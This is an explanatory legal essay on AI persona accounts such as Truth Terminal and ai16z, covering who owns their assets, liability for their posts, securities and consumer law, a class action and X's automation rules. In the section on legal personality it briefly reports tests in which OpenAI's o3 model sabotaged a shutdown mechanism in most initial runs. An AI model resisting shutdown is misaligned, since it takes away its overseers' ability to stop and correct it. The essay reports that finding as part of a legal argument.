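Software cannot own property, make contracts or be sued. The rights and duties connected with an AI persona therefore belong to people, or to companies and other entities that people form.

Hoppe (2026) points out in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that AI-run crypto wallets can move money without bearing any legal responsibility for it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a wallet removes the need for a person to approve each payment, but the operator can still shut down the servers.

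The same problem arises when somebody wants to act for an AI in court. Cripps' *We were asked to represent a sentient AI* (2026) describes an enquiry from a person who claimed to represent a sentient AI and wanted the law firm to defend it against its creator. A client must be able to give instructions and owe fees, so only the person who wrote in could have been the client.

### Truth Terminal's property before the foundation

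Until January 2025, Ayrey was the most likely legal owner of the money in Truth Terminal's wallet. A gift needs a recipient who can own it, and he held the private key. He could have argued that he held the money on trust, meaning that he legally owned it but had to use it for somebody else's benefit. In October 2024 he promised to move the wallet to a legal entity "(trust or similar)" designed to meet the bot's needs, according to ChainCatcher. But a promise to set up a trust later does not normally create one. New Zealand trust law, like the English law it came from, also generally requires human beneficiaries or a charitable purpose.

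On 27 November 2024 Ayrey announced that he was moving the funds to a "globally distributed multisig address", according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* (2024). He also renewed his October promise not to trade until the wallet's governance was clear. A multisig wallet pays out only when several private keys sign, so no single keyholder can spend the money alone. It also reduces the risk of theft. If a wallet has five keys and needs three, and a thief has a 2 per cent chance of stealing each key in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing the money that year is about 0.008 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a wallet with a single key. But a multisig determines only who can move the money. The keyholders might have been acting for Ayrey as its owner, as trustees, or as partners in a joint project, and their duties would differ in each case.

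Ayrey's claim to the model is fairly clear. Under Meta's Llama 3 licence, Meta owns the original model and users own the modifications they make. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, reaches a similar result through accession, the rule that the owner of a thing generally owns what comes from it, as the owner of a cow also owns its calf. Fagan favours this rule for any AI that people can trace to its originator, because it rewards investment and leaves somebody accountable.

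Fagan would give ownership of an untraceable AI running on rented servers to the first party that gains access and takes custody. The main concern is tax, since the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that owners could renounce a money-making bot, avoid tax on its income and still enjoy its services. The bot could then undercut taxed competitors. Fagan proposes paying bounties for capturing such bots when they aren't worth enough to attract a new owner. Truth Terminal, however independent it may seem, is not ownerless, because Ayrey has always identified himself publicly.

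Ownership of the posts depends on the country. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, so the individual posts probably have no copyright in the United States. Ayrey might still have rights there in a collection he selected and arranged. New Zealand's Copyright Act treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, and that person would probably be Ayrey. The name "Truth Terminal" could become a trade mark through use in business, but only a person or legal entity could own it.

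### The foundation of January 2025

The foundation that took over the bot's intellectual property and wallet is meant to protect the project from outside interference and provide legal and development help, according to ChainCatcher. It can also hire staff, give grants and buy equipment such as AI chips. Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution and said he eventually wanted Truth Terminal to be an autonomous entity.

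Pirate Wires describes the foundation as letting the AI enter contracts "with the help of human custodians". Legally, the custodians would be making those contracts on the foundation's behalf, and the other party could sue the foundation for breaking them.

The legal form is unclear from the word "foundation" alone. In Switzerland, Panama and the Cayman Islands, a foundation can be an entity with its own legal personality and no shareholders. New Zealand has no such form, and organisations there that call themselves foundations are often trusts. ChainCatcher's summary of the announcement gives no country of registration and names no board members. It mentions a finance committee and a planned "sustainable council structure", so the arrangements for long-term control were unfinished.

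The finance committee and Ayrey discussed the wallet in early January, then accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for part of the Fartcoin. The sale closed at noon on 21 January. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, quotes Ayrey's condition that the buyer hold the tokens "responsibly", meaning that the buyer would avoid selling in a way that affected the market price. Such a promise is hard to enforce unless the seller knows who the buyer is, though the buyer may have been anonymous only to the public.

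Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, which the foundation planned to hold for the long term. This created a conflict of interest if Ayrey still had the 1.25 million GOAT he had disclosed in October, because the purchase would have supported the price of his own tokens. Buying more GOAT was also a risky way to provide for the bot's future, because the token had already fallen far from its peak.

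People made these decisions, which may have protected the money from what the bot wrote. According to Pirate Wires, the model repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. If a model's words could transfer property, those offers might have given the wallet's contents to Ayrey, who had trained the model and could choose among its drafts.

### What each legal structure does

The operator of a persona can hold the persona's assets personally or through several kinds of entity. The details vary by country, but these are the main differences.

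| Structure | Who controls the assets | Who pays tax | Who pays for debts and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ownership | The operator | The operator | The operator, without limit |
| Company | Directors chosen by shareholders | The company on profits, and often shareholders on dividends | The company. Shareholders normally risk only their investment |
| Trust | Trustees, who must follow the trust's terms | The trustees or beneficiaries | The trustees, who can usually reclaim proper expenses from the trust |
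| Foundation with legal personality | A board bound by the foundation's purposes | The foundation, unless it qualifies for an exemption | The foundation |
| Decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) | Members who vote, or code that applies agreed rules | The entity if registered, otherwise often the members | The entity if registered, otherwise possibly the members |

A DAO is a group that runs itself through votes or rules recorded on a blockchain. If it isn't registered as a legal entity, its members may have no protection from personal liability. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a federal judge in California let a claim proceed on the theory that a DAO was a general partnership, whose partners are liable for its debts. Andreessen's firm, a16z, was one of the investors facing that claim. Wyoming and Tennessee let DAOs register as legal entities, but *Toward Web 4.0* lists as an open question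 whether a Wyoming DAO could have AI members.

Gifts of tokens can leave an operator with a serious tax problem. Some countries tax certain airdrops as income, at their value on arrival. Suppose an operator there accepts tokens worth $1 million on paper and owes 30 per cent in tax. If the price falls by 90 per cent before the operator sells, the tokens bring in at most $100,000, but the tax bill is still $300,000. A legal entity can protect the operator's house and savings from this debt, but the debt is still owed.

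A foundation without shareholders suits Ayrey's claim that the money is for the bot, because nobody can demand a dividend. It also leaves nobody with a shareholder's financial reason to monitor the custodians. The bot can't sue them if they waste the money, so outsiders would need published accounts or an independent supervisor to check the spending.

Banks and exchanges also need to identify their customers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents that buy and sell, asks who the customer is when an agent controls a wallet, and notes that no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions. For Truth Terminal, the customer would in practice be the foundation and the people who control it.

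### Who answers for a harmful post?

Suppose Bosun, the imaginary ship's cat that runs on ElizaOS, falsely posts that a named fishmonger sells rotten herring. If Bosun's operator approved the post, the fishmonger's best claim is against the operator, who chose to publish it. It is no defence that a model wrote the post. In countries with English-style defamation law, the fishmonger generally wouldn't have to prove negligence, but in the United States a private person must usually prove at least that.

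A legal entity wouldn't remove this liability. If a foundation's custodian approved the post as part of the job, the fishmonger could probably sue both the foundation and the custodian, because people remain liable for wrongs they commit themselves. The foundation therefore gives Ayrey little protection for posts he personally approves.

Responsibility is harder to assign for posts that nobody reads in advance. Under agency law, a principal is often responsible for what an agent does on the principal's behalf, and an employer for wrongs that employees commit at work. But the law traditionally defines an agent as a person and treats software as a tool. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) therefore predicts that it will be difficult to hold a company's founder vicariously liable for autonomous AI agents, meaning liable for the agents' wrongs without personal fault.

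Courts can treat software's output as the operator's own statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

Negligence asks whether the operator took reasonable care. Some American courts compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

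B < P × L

where P is the reduction in probability that the precaution would achieve. Suppose Bosun sends 960 replies a day, the most that ElizaOS's default settings allow, and one in 100,000 causes $50,000 of damage. The expected harm is $480 a day. Reading every reply for ten seconds takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, which costs $80 at $30 an hour. If the reader catches half the harmful replies, reading prevents $240 of expected harm a day and is clearly worth the cost. If only one reply in a million is harmful, it prevents $24, and an automatic filter might be enough.

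These figures are invented, and courts rarely have such precise ones. But the calculation shows why an operator can't escape blame by never checking what the persona posts. An operator who knows that a persona tends to insult people, or who leaves a post up after a complaint, has more reason to act and less excuse not to.

The fishmonger would have a much weaker claim against ElizaOS's developers, because they supplied a general tool, while the operator wrote the character, chose the plugins and decided whether to review the replies. The claim would be stronger if the developers had known of a specific dangerous fault and neither fixed it nor warned users.

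Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, but it is poorly suited to false statements. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over defects in a chatbot app rather than the ideas or expression in its words. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it doesn't cover damaged reputations or purely financial losses, and it exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

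The maker of the base model is even further removed from a persona's posts. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host, Mark Walters, to embezzlement. OpenAI won in a Georgia court, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. That claim concerned OpenAI's own chatbot, whereas Ayrey downloaded Meta's model, retrained it on his provocations and chose its posts, so it would be very hard to blame Meta for one of them. A company that runs the model on its own servers has more control, since it can filter requests or cut off a customer after complaints. The court in *Garcia* also allowed a claim against Google as an alleged component supplier, so a company can face a claim even if it didn't make the final product.

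If Bosun's operator approved a post promising that a token would double in value, a buyer could allege deceit if the operator knew the promise was baseless, or negligent misstatement if the operator was careless. Either way, the buyer must normally show that they relied on the post, and a court may doubt that it was reasonable to rely on a post by a cartoon cat. Securities and consumer laws can impose further duties.

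The evidence in all these cases would include the drafts the operator saw and the one they chose. *SoK* recommends that financial agents keep records of the model's reasoning as well as their transactions. These records could also help an honest operator, for example by proving that an attacker had planted a false memory.

### Should an AI have legal personality?

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. It doesn't require consciousness, and an entity may have some rights without having all of a human's. Novara Media's *Do Androids Dream of Human Rights?* (2026) mentions companies' religious rights and New Zealand's recognition of rivers as legal persons. The Whanganui River, for example, has human representatives. Ayrey's custodians play a similar role for Truth Terminal, but the legal person is the foundation, not the AI.

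*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most developed recent proposal, the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would list its human owners, and each of its acts would need a digital certificate. An AI manager could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, and a bank could check these before making a payment.

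The register would help victims find the people behind an AI, which is useful whether or not AI systems have goals. It would have answered some questions about who was behind Truth Terminal's wallet. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that take significant public actions, because people dealing in illegal goods won't register voluntarily and accident victims can't choose whom they deal with.

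Their second argument is that the law should influence AI systems directly. People can't supervise every decision by a fast, capable agent, so penalties on owners won't prevent all harm. If an A-corp loses money when it breaks the law, and the AI systems running it need that money for computing power, those systems should learn to obey it. A-corps whose systems manage money badly would go out of business.

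This depends on AI systems that protect their resources over long periods. Truth Terminal was a poor candidate because it kept offering its fortune to Ayrey, but more capable agents may be better ones. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed. The tests suggest that threats to a model's operation can affect its behaviour, but they don't establish that a fine would deter it from defaming someone.

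The main worry is that an A-corp would shield its owners. Suppose an owner starts one with $10,000, takes out $200,000 in profits and leaves only the original $10,000. The A-corp then causes $1 million of losses. With limited liability, the victims can collect $10,000 from the A-corp and nothing from the owner. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when they abuse a company's separate status, and can recover money that owners removed to cheat creditors. But victims would have to win those cases, and even recovering the whole $200,000 would leave them $790,000 short. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

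Compulsory insurance would address the shortfall more directly. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes holding an agent's human sponsor fully liable at first, then gradually moving to insurance and to crypto deposits that can compensate victims. A deposit in the persona's own token would be poor security, because the scandal that harmed the victims would probably also sink the token's price.

Persona accounts raise another objection, because an operator who reads twenty drafts can often find one that "decides" what the operator already wanted. If the law treated that draft as the AI's own decision, the operator could choose the outcome and let the A-corp take the blame. Making people liable for the outputs they select would prevent this, but it would require evidence of the selection.

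*Toward Web 4.0* summarises the legal scholar Baeyaert's argument against formal personality for AI. Baeyaert would instead hold people responsible through existing strict, vicarious and product liability. This suits Truth Terminal, whose operator is easy to find. It works less well when a user instructs one agent, which instructs another, and nobody can establish whose instruction caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge a fear that successful A-corps could accumulate much of the economy's wealth. They answer that governments could tax and redistribute it, which assumes that governments would remain strong enough to do so.

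Legislators have so far mostly rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its public bodies from recognising AI as a person. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that advanced robots could be given the status of "electronic persons", but the EU never created that status.

These bans may not prevent software from running a company. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a person could form a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave it with no members. Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, so the plan may fail. An A-corp would avoid that problem by keeping its human owners. A ban on personhood for AI might not apply to it, because the legal person would be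 the company rather than the AI.

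## When do AI persona tokens break securities and consumer law?

In the United States, selling a token to the public can be illegal if the token is an unregistered security or if its promoters deceive buyers. GOAT was very probably not a security. ai16z was more likely to be one, because its first buyers put money into a managed fund, but no court has ruled on either token. Laws against fraud and deceptive advertising can apply to both.

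### The Howey test

A company that sells a security to the American public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. If it does neither, buyers can demand their money back without proving that anyone lied to them.

The legal definition of a security includes stocks, bonds and "investment contracts", but not crypto tokens as such. The Supreme Court defined an investment contract in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). Howey's company sold small pieces of a Florida citrus grove, along with contracts under which an affiliated company tended the trees, sold the fruit and paid each buyer a share of the profits. The buyers did not want to farm, and the Court held that they had invested in a business even though they had formally bought land.

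An investment contract needs four elements, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Implications of the SEC’s Stance that Meme Coins are not Securities* (2025) sets them out:

1. Buyers put in money.
2. Their money goes into a common enterprise.
3. They have good reason to expect a profit.
4. That profit depends on other people's work in running or building the business.

Many courts treat the last two as one element, which makes no difference to the result.

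Recent memecoin cases have failed because the plaintiffs did not show a common enterprise. Investors can show one through horizontal commonality, where their money is pooled and they share the profits and losses in proportion. Some courts also accept vertical commonality, where the promoter's fortunes rise and fall with the investors'.

Lee Greenfield lost more than $40,000 on a memecoin promoted by Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic athlete. In *Azad v. Jenner* (2026), he argued before the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California that the holders' fortunes were tied together because each of them gained or lost the same percentage. The court disagreed because nobody had pooled their money. Greenfield's reasoning would also put everyone who owns gold in business together. The court contrasted Jenner's coin with tokens from companies such as Telegram and Kik, which spent the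 proceeds on technology that was supposed to make the token more valuable.

The argument for vertical commonality failed because Jenner took 3 per cent of every trade. On $10 million of trading, she would earn $300,000 whether the price rose or fell. She also held many of the tokens, but had paid little or nothing for them.

In New York, Judge Colleen McMahon reached a similar result on 31 August 2026 in a lawsuit over pump.fun. The investor who sued had argued that every token made on the site was a security, according to The Block's *Investor sues Pump.fun for losses on ‘highly-volatile’ memecoins, alleging securities violations*. The ruling concerned only two tokens, FRED and GRIFFAIN. McMahon held that putting SOL into a token's pricing pool doesn't by itself create a common enterprise, according to Solana Compass' *Federal Judge Clears Solana Labs and Foundation from Burwick Law's Class-Action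 Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs had described insiders who bought early, drove up the price and left before the crash, which McMahon called "the opposite of the shared fortunes a common venture requires".

Both rulings follow the test, but they oddly make it harder for buyers to use the law on unregistered securities when an arrangement is more one-sided. A developer who receives most of Virtuals' trading fee on a token, for example, earns money much as Jenner did.

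### What regulators and Congress have done

SEC staff said in their *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* of 27 February 2025 that sales of typical memecoins are not sales of securities. They reasoned that promoters do not pool buyers' money to develop anything, and that prices depend on speculation and market sentiment. In their view, promoters who mainly hype a coin and get it listed on exchanges are not doing the managerial work that *Howey* requires. The staff added that federal securities law therefore does not protect buyers.

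The statement had no legal force, and the SEC's commissioners had neither approved nor disapproved it. It didn't settle the status of any particular coin, and it excluded products that sellers call memecoins to disguise an investment. The staff also warned that other federal and state agencies could pursue fraud.

The commissioners replaced it with their own interpretation on 17 March 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates commodity derivatives, joined them, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Clarifies Application of Securities Laws to Cryptoassets* (2026). The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) classifies memecoins as "digital collectibles", alongside digital art and trading cards. A collectible is not itself a security, but its sale can become an investment contract if the seller promises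 important managerial work from which buyers would reasonably expect to profit. The SEC's examples of collectibles include WIF, a memecoin about a dog in a hat, but not GOAT.

Courts don't have to follow this interpretation. The judge in Greenfield's case noted that the interpretation agreed with his conclusion but did not rely on it. In Florida, a federal judge refused to reconsider a ruling against a crypto founder because the interpretation had not changed the law (Mealey's *Judge Denies New Motion To Reconsider Ruling In Cryptocurrency Sale Dispute* (2026)).

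Congress could change the law, but it has not yet passed the main bill on the subject, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would divide oversight of crypto between the two agencies. The Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that the vote on taking up the bill was 49 to 50 and that it was still pending on 22 October.

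### Was GOAT a security?

GOAT's buyers invested money, and many hoped for a profit, but the other two elements of the Howey test, a common enterprise and reliance on the efforts of others, are missing. The buyers' SOL went into a trading pool or to sellers, and nobody collected it to build a product. The anonymous creator promised no further work.

A buyer would have a weak argument that Truth Terminal supplied the missing effort by promising to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus. The bot was promising promotion rather than a business plan, and neither it nor Ayrey issued the token. Under the SEC and CFTC interpretation, buyers can't reasonably rely on a third party's promises unless the issuer authorised them or colluded in making them.

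If evidence showed that Ayrey had secretly arranged the launch with the token's creator, the argument about third parties would no longer hold. A court would still have to find a common enterprise, and the Jenner and pump.fun rulings suggest that it would not find one.

### Was ai16z a security?

The case is much stronger for ai16z, at least for people who took part in its launch on daos.fun. They put money into one fund, which was supposed to invest it and pay holders a share of the profits on a fixed date. This is a clear example of horizontal commonality. In a close precedent, the SEC concluded in 2017 that the tokens sold by The DAO, an online organisation that raised cryptocurrency to finance projects, were securities even though holders could vote.

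AI persona tokens raise the unusual question of whether an AI's work counts as "the efforts of others". The SEC's interpretation excludes from securities "digital commodities", whose value comes from the programmed operation of a working system. A defendant might argue that an autonomous investing agent is like such a system, so the fund had no manager. That argument is weak for ai16z because the autonomous investor was still only a plan, and buyers depended on Shaw Walters and his team to build it. The daos.fun arrangement also gave holders a claim on a fund's assets or profits, which a digital commodity does not.

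Members' tips offer a better defence, because an investor who does the essential work is not relying on others. But the developers controlled the software that would weigh the tips, and a holder could profit without giving one.

The case is weaker for people who bought near the peak. They bought from other traders rather than from the fund, at prices far above the value of its assets, so they can hardly have expected the fund's investments to justify the price. The project's promise of autonomous trading "in the near future" was also vague, and the SEC gives more weight to detailed plans with milestones, staff and funding. This creates another odd incentive, since publishing a careful plan exposes a founder to more legal risk than posting slogans.

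Under the SEC's interpretation, one way an investment contract can end is for the issuer to announce clearly and publicly that it has given up. Walters's declaration in August 2026 that the token was dead would probably qualify, but it would not cancel any liability for earlier false statements or for an unregistered sale.

### Fraud, manipulation and endorsements

Whether a token is a security affects which rules apply, but much of the law against deception doesn't depend on it.

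| Rule | Covers only securities? | Requires intent or recklessness? | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of securities | Yes | No | The SEC and buyers |
| Securities fraud | Yes | Usually | The SEC and investors. Prosecutors must prove a wilful offence |
| Commodity fraud and manipulation | No | Yes | The CFTC and, in some cases, traders |
| Wire fraud | No | Intent | Prosecutors. Victims can use it as part of a racketeering claim |
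| New York consumer law | No | No | The state and injured consumers |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | No | No | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

To prove ordinary fraud, a buyer must generally show that somebody made a false statement about an important fact, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was, and meant people to rely on it. The buyer must also show that relying on it caused a loss. Truth Terminal's post endorsing GOAT and calling it a funny meme makes hardly any factual claims that could be false.

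Manipulation means giving a false impression of supply, demand or price. In a wash trade, for example, one person trades with themselves through two wallets to make a token look actively traded. Market makers continually offer to buy and sell, which is legal and often useful. In *Beckwith v. Yu*, Jonathan Beckwith alleges that Zerebro's founders did this secretly, so that buyers mistook trading by insiders for public interest in an AI product.

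Proving deception may not be enough to recover trading losses. Judge McMahon let two plaintiffs continue with racketeering claims against pump.fun's parent company and three of its founders, based partly on alleged wire fraud. She allowed claims over fees and badly executed trades, but dismissed those for trading losses because the plaintiffs had not shown that the alleged conduct directly caused the losses. If a trader lost $5,000 when a token crashed and paid $100 in fees, only the $100 would fall within the surviving claims, unless poor execution had added to the loss.

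The FTC expects endorsers to disclose any connection with the seller, such as payment, that readers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. The disclosure should be hard to miss and normally belongs with the endorsement. Since 2023 the FTC's guides have covered endorsers that only appear to be people, including virtual influencers. Securities law is stricter and requires a promoter paid by the issuer to disclose both the payment and its amount.

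By mid-October 2024, the wallet linked to Truth Terminal held more than $600,000 worth of GOAT, so its custodian had a financial interest in the token's price while the bot was still promoting it. Ayrey disclosed his own holding, but a follower who read only the bot's posts could easily have missed this. The FTC's guides don't fit this case well because strangers sent the tokens and there was no deal with a seller. They fit Luna better, because its makers' software gave LUNA to X users, and anyone who praised the token in return should have disclosed the payment.

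### Whose intent counts when a model wrote the post?

Courts look for intent in people and companies, so a language model cannot be the guilty party. If a person approved the post, the main question is what that person knew.

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that, under the main securities fraud rule, the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to publish it. The Court compared this to a speech, which belongs to the person who delivers it even if a speechwriter drafted it. By this reasoning, an operator who approves a model's posts is the speaker, and the model is the speechwriter. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Court held that someone who knowingly sends out another person's false statement can also be liable.

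The Jenner case also involved AI-generated content, a picture Jenner had posted of herself in a crowd, with a sign promising to make everyone rich. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California simply treated the post as part of her promotion.

Suppose an AI persona drafts a post claiming that its token's treasury has doubled, when it has actually shrunk. An operator who knows this and approves the post anyway has the knowledge that fraud requires. An operator who approves it without checking the balance may be reckless. If the operator checked and a faulty display showed the wrong balance, there is no fraud, but New York's consumer law could still apply because it doesn't require intent.

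Opinions are harder to judge than factual claims. An opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't hold it, but nobody can establish whether a model believes what it writes. Zerebro, for example, once told a chat that its own token was a good investment. A court would have to ask whether the people behind the bot approved that message or knew facts that made it misleading.

If nobody read the post beforehand, the operator's instructions and earlier conduct become the best evidence of what the operator knew and intended. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated crypto trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's knowledge and intent. That program always produced the same output from the same input. The operator of a language model cannot predict each sentence it writes, but can predict that a bot instructed to promote a token will praise it.

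Shared accounts also make it harder to prove who said what. Beckwith attributes statements from Zerebro's official channels to both founders when readers couldn't tell who was speaking. That may be enough to start a lawsuit, but he would eventually need evidence of who wrote or approved each statement.

### The ai16z class action

In April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, who lives in Spain, filed a proposed class action in the federal court for the Southern District of New York (case 1:26-cv-03238). Claim Depot dates the filing to 20 April, and Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* dates it to 21 April. Burwick Law, the firm behind the pump.fun lawsuit, represented him. The defendants were Walters, his company Eliza Labs, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the ai16z DAO and 50 unnamed parties.

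Pikabea wanted to represent everyone who bought the project's ai16z token, which ELIZAOS later replaced, between its launch and the filing of the lawsuit. The complaint identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses. That is only about 1 per cent of the ai16z wallets in Yu and colleagues' study, so many more people probably lost money.

Pikabea mainly alleged that the defendants had advertised an autonomous AI investor when people were operating it by hand. He relied partly on a Protos report from 30 October 2024, six days after the launch. The report helps his case because it is early evidence of human control, but the defendants can argue that anyone who bought later could have read it. The project's own notes had described autonomous trading as still to come.

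Pikabea also alleged that the defendants had used the project's name and its Marc AIndreessen persona to borrow the reputation of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) without permission. In January 2025 Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto arm, said on a podcast that a16z had no connection with the project and had demanded that it change its name. Many buyers must have recognised the names as a parody, but the real Andreessen's friendly posts about the project could have led some to think he was involved.

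Other allegations concerned insiders. Blockport lists three wallet sales near the peak, worth about $9.8 million in total. Pikabea alleged that a wallet linked to a managing partner known as "Logan" had sold just before Walters made a public announcement. He also alleged that 40 per cent of the new token supply went to insiders, including 15 per cent to undisclosed private investors and 10 per cent to the team.

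The complaint made six claims:

- deceptive business practices under New York law
- false advertising under New York law
- violation of California's Unfair Competition Law
- violation of California's False Advertising Law
- negligent misrepresentation
- unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept money they should in fairness return.

Pikabea asked for compensation, triple damages, the return of profits, control over the defendants' crypto assets and an order to stop the alleged deception.

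He did not claim that the token was a security, so the case would not have tested ai16z under *Howey*. He may have left that claim out partly because buyers generally have only a year to sue over an unregistered sale, and 18 months had passed since the launch. The consumer claims were also difficult because New York's statutes generally cover deception that takes place in New York, and Pikabea lived in Spain. Beckwith, a Canadian, anticipated a similar objection to the court's power to hear his case, and pointed to an unnamed New York buyer who had lost $10,435.41 on Zerebro and to Solana Labs' office in the city.

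In April, Odilitime, a core developer, gave the project's first public answer, calling the lawsuit meritless and saying the team had code to prove it had built everything it committed to (ElizaOS (2026)). The software existed, and many developers used it. But the dispute was over whether an agent ran the fund, and a working framework for building agents doesn't show that one did.

In August, Walters announced a settlement. He called the claims "ridiculous" but said the team didn't have the money to fight them, according to The Block. The Defiant reports that he said he owned none of the token. By his account, the project gave its remaining treasury and available funds to a group of holders. Neither outlet gives the amount. Even $1 million would be only about $250 for each of the 3,945 wallets, before legal fees.

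The settlement does not show whether the allegations were true. No court found that people had operated the agent by hand, that the names misled buyers or that insiders had traded on secret information. Defendants often settle because they can't afford a trial, and plaintiffs often settle because a bankrupt defendant can't pay.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law depends less on whether a token is a security. The EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, has applied in full since 30 December 2024 and covers many tokens that are not financial instruments. Anyone who offers such a token to the public must usually publish a document describing the project and its risks, although small offers are exempt. This requirement would be hard to enforce against an anonymous creator like GOAT's. A token that represents a share in a managed fund, as ai16z's did at launch, might instead fall under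 the EU's rules for investment funds.

MiCA also has a manipulation rule that fits persona accounts well. It prohibits people from buying a token, voicing an opinion about it in the media and then profiting from the effect on its price, unless they disclose their interest when they voice the opinion. The rule applies to tokens that trade on a regulated platform or whose backers have applied to list them on one. An operator who had bought a token and planned to sell after the bot praised it would need to disclose that interest where the bot's readers could see it.

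The UK regulates the promotion itself. Since October 2023, anyone who promotes most crypto tokens to people in Britain in the course of business has needed authorisation, approval from a suitable firm or an exemption. The rule covers memecoins, and it covers posts from abroad that can have an effect in the UK. Breaking it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the post was false. For an account like Truth Terminal, the main dispute would be whether an artist's experiment had become a business once its wallet accumulated tokens.

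## How do social platforms treat automated persona accounts?

X allows AI persona accounts, but operators must label automated accounts and get permission before a model replies to people. X's rules depend mostly on how a post reaches the site rather than who wrote it, so they fit an unsupervised bot better than Truth Terminal, whose posts Ayrey approves. Disclosure laws in California and the European Union have a similar problem.

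### What X requires

In March 2020, X began requiring developers to indicate clearly that an account was a bot and who ran it, according to Engadget's *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots* (2020). The rule was already four years old when Truth Terminal joined the site in June 2024.

X now requires an automated account to show an "Automated" label, state in its bio that it is a bot and who runs it, and link to an account that a person manages. The automated account may post only through the API, X's official interface for programs. Anyone who automates the website itself risks permanent suspension. Free API access is for non-commercial use only, so an operator who makes money from a persona has to pay for access.

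X's *Authenticity* (2025) requires a parody account to carry a parody label, use a different picture from its target's, and put a word such as "parody" at the start of its name and in its bio. ai16z's Marc AIndreessen persona would need all of these today. The same policy bans the sale or transfer of accounts, so a company that sells the public a token named after a persona can't include the persona's X account in the sale.

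In February 2026, X stopped letting programs reply to a post through its API unless the original poster has mentioned or quoted the replying account, according to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026). X's rules had long banned unsolicited automated replies, but the API had not blocked them before this change.

X's *Automation rules* (2026), last updated in April, also require an AI reply bot to have "prior written and explicit approval." The bot may send one reply per interaction, only to people who have asked for one or clearly want one, and it must stop when asked. Following an account doesn't count as asking for a reply. An ElizaOS agent that scores strangers' posts and joins their conversations would break these rules.

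Automated accounts also must not send people profanity or other sensitive material unless the recipients have shown they want it. Many of Truth Terminal's replies about goatse would probably break this rule, though someone who asks the bot about goatse has arguably consented.

### Is a post automated if a person approves it?

X has no separate category for posts that a model writes and a person approves. X's *About automated account labels* defines automated accounts as those that "perform programmed actions through the X API" and the label as a sign that an account is not run by a human.

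If Ayrey picks a draft and pastes it into the X app, the labelling rule probably doesn't apply, even though the model wrote every word, because no program has acted on X. If he instead clicks a button and his own software sends the same text through the API, a program has performed the action, and the account probably needs the label. The label would then indicate to readers that no human runs the account, although Ayrey chose the post.

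A person who posts a model's replies by hand arguably isn't operating an automated reply bot and so wouldn't need X's approval. But if the person approves the replies and software posts them through the API, X will block the uninvited ones, because the API can't detect whether anybody read them first.

X bans deceptive "fake personas" regardless of how their posts reach the site. The ban shouldn't affect a character that its operator openly presents as AI, but it does cover an operator who passes a model off as a real person to deceive people.

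### Eliza Labs v. X

The best-known dispute over access to X involves Eliza Labs, the company behind ElizaOS. In June 2025 X suspended the accounts of the company and its founder, Shaw Walters. Eliza Labs sued X in a federal court in California on 27 August, according to Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025).

Eliza Labs alleged that X had obtained technical information from it, accused it of breaking the terms of service and demanded $50,000 a month for an enterprise licence. According to Eliza Labs, X then removed the company's accounts and launched copycat products. Eliza Labs argued that X was using its power as a platform to get rid of a competitor, in breach of antitrust law.

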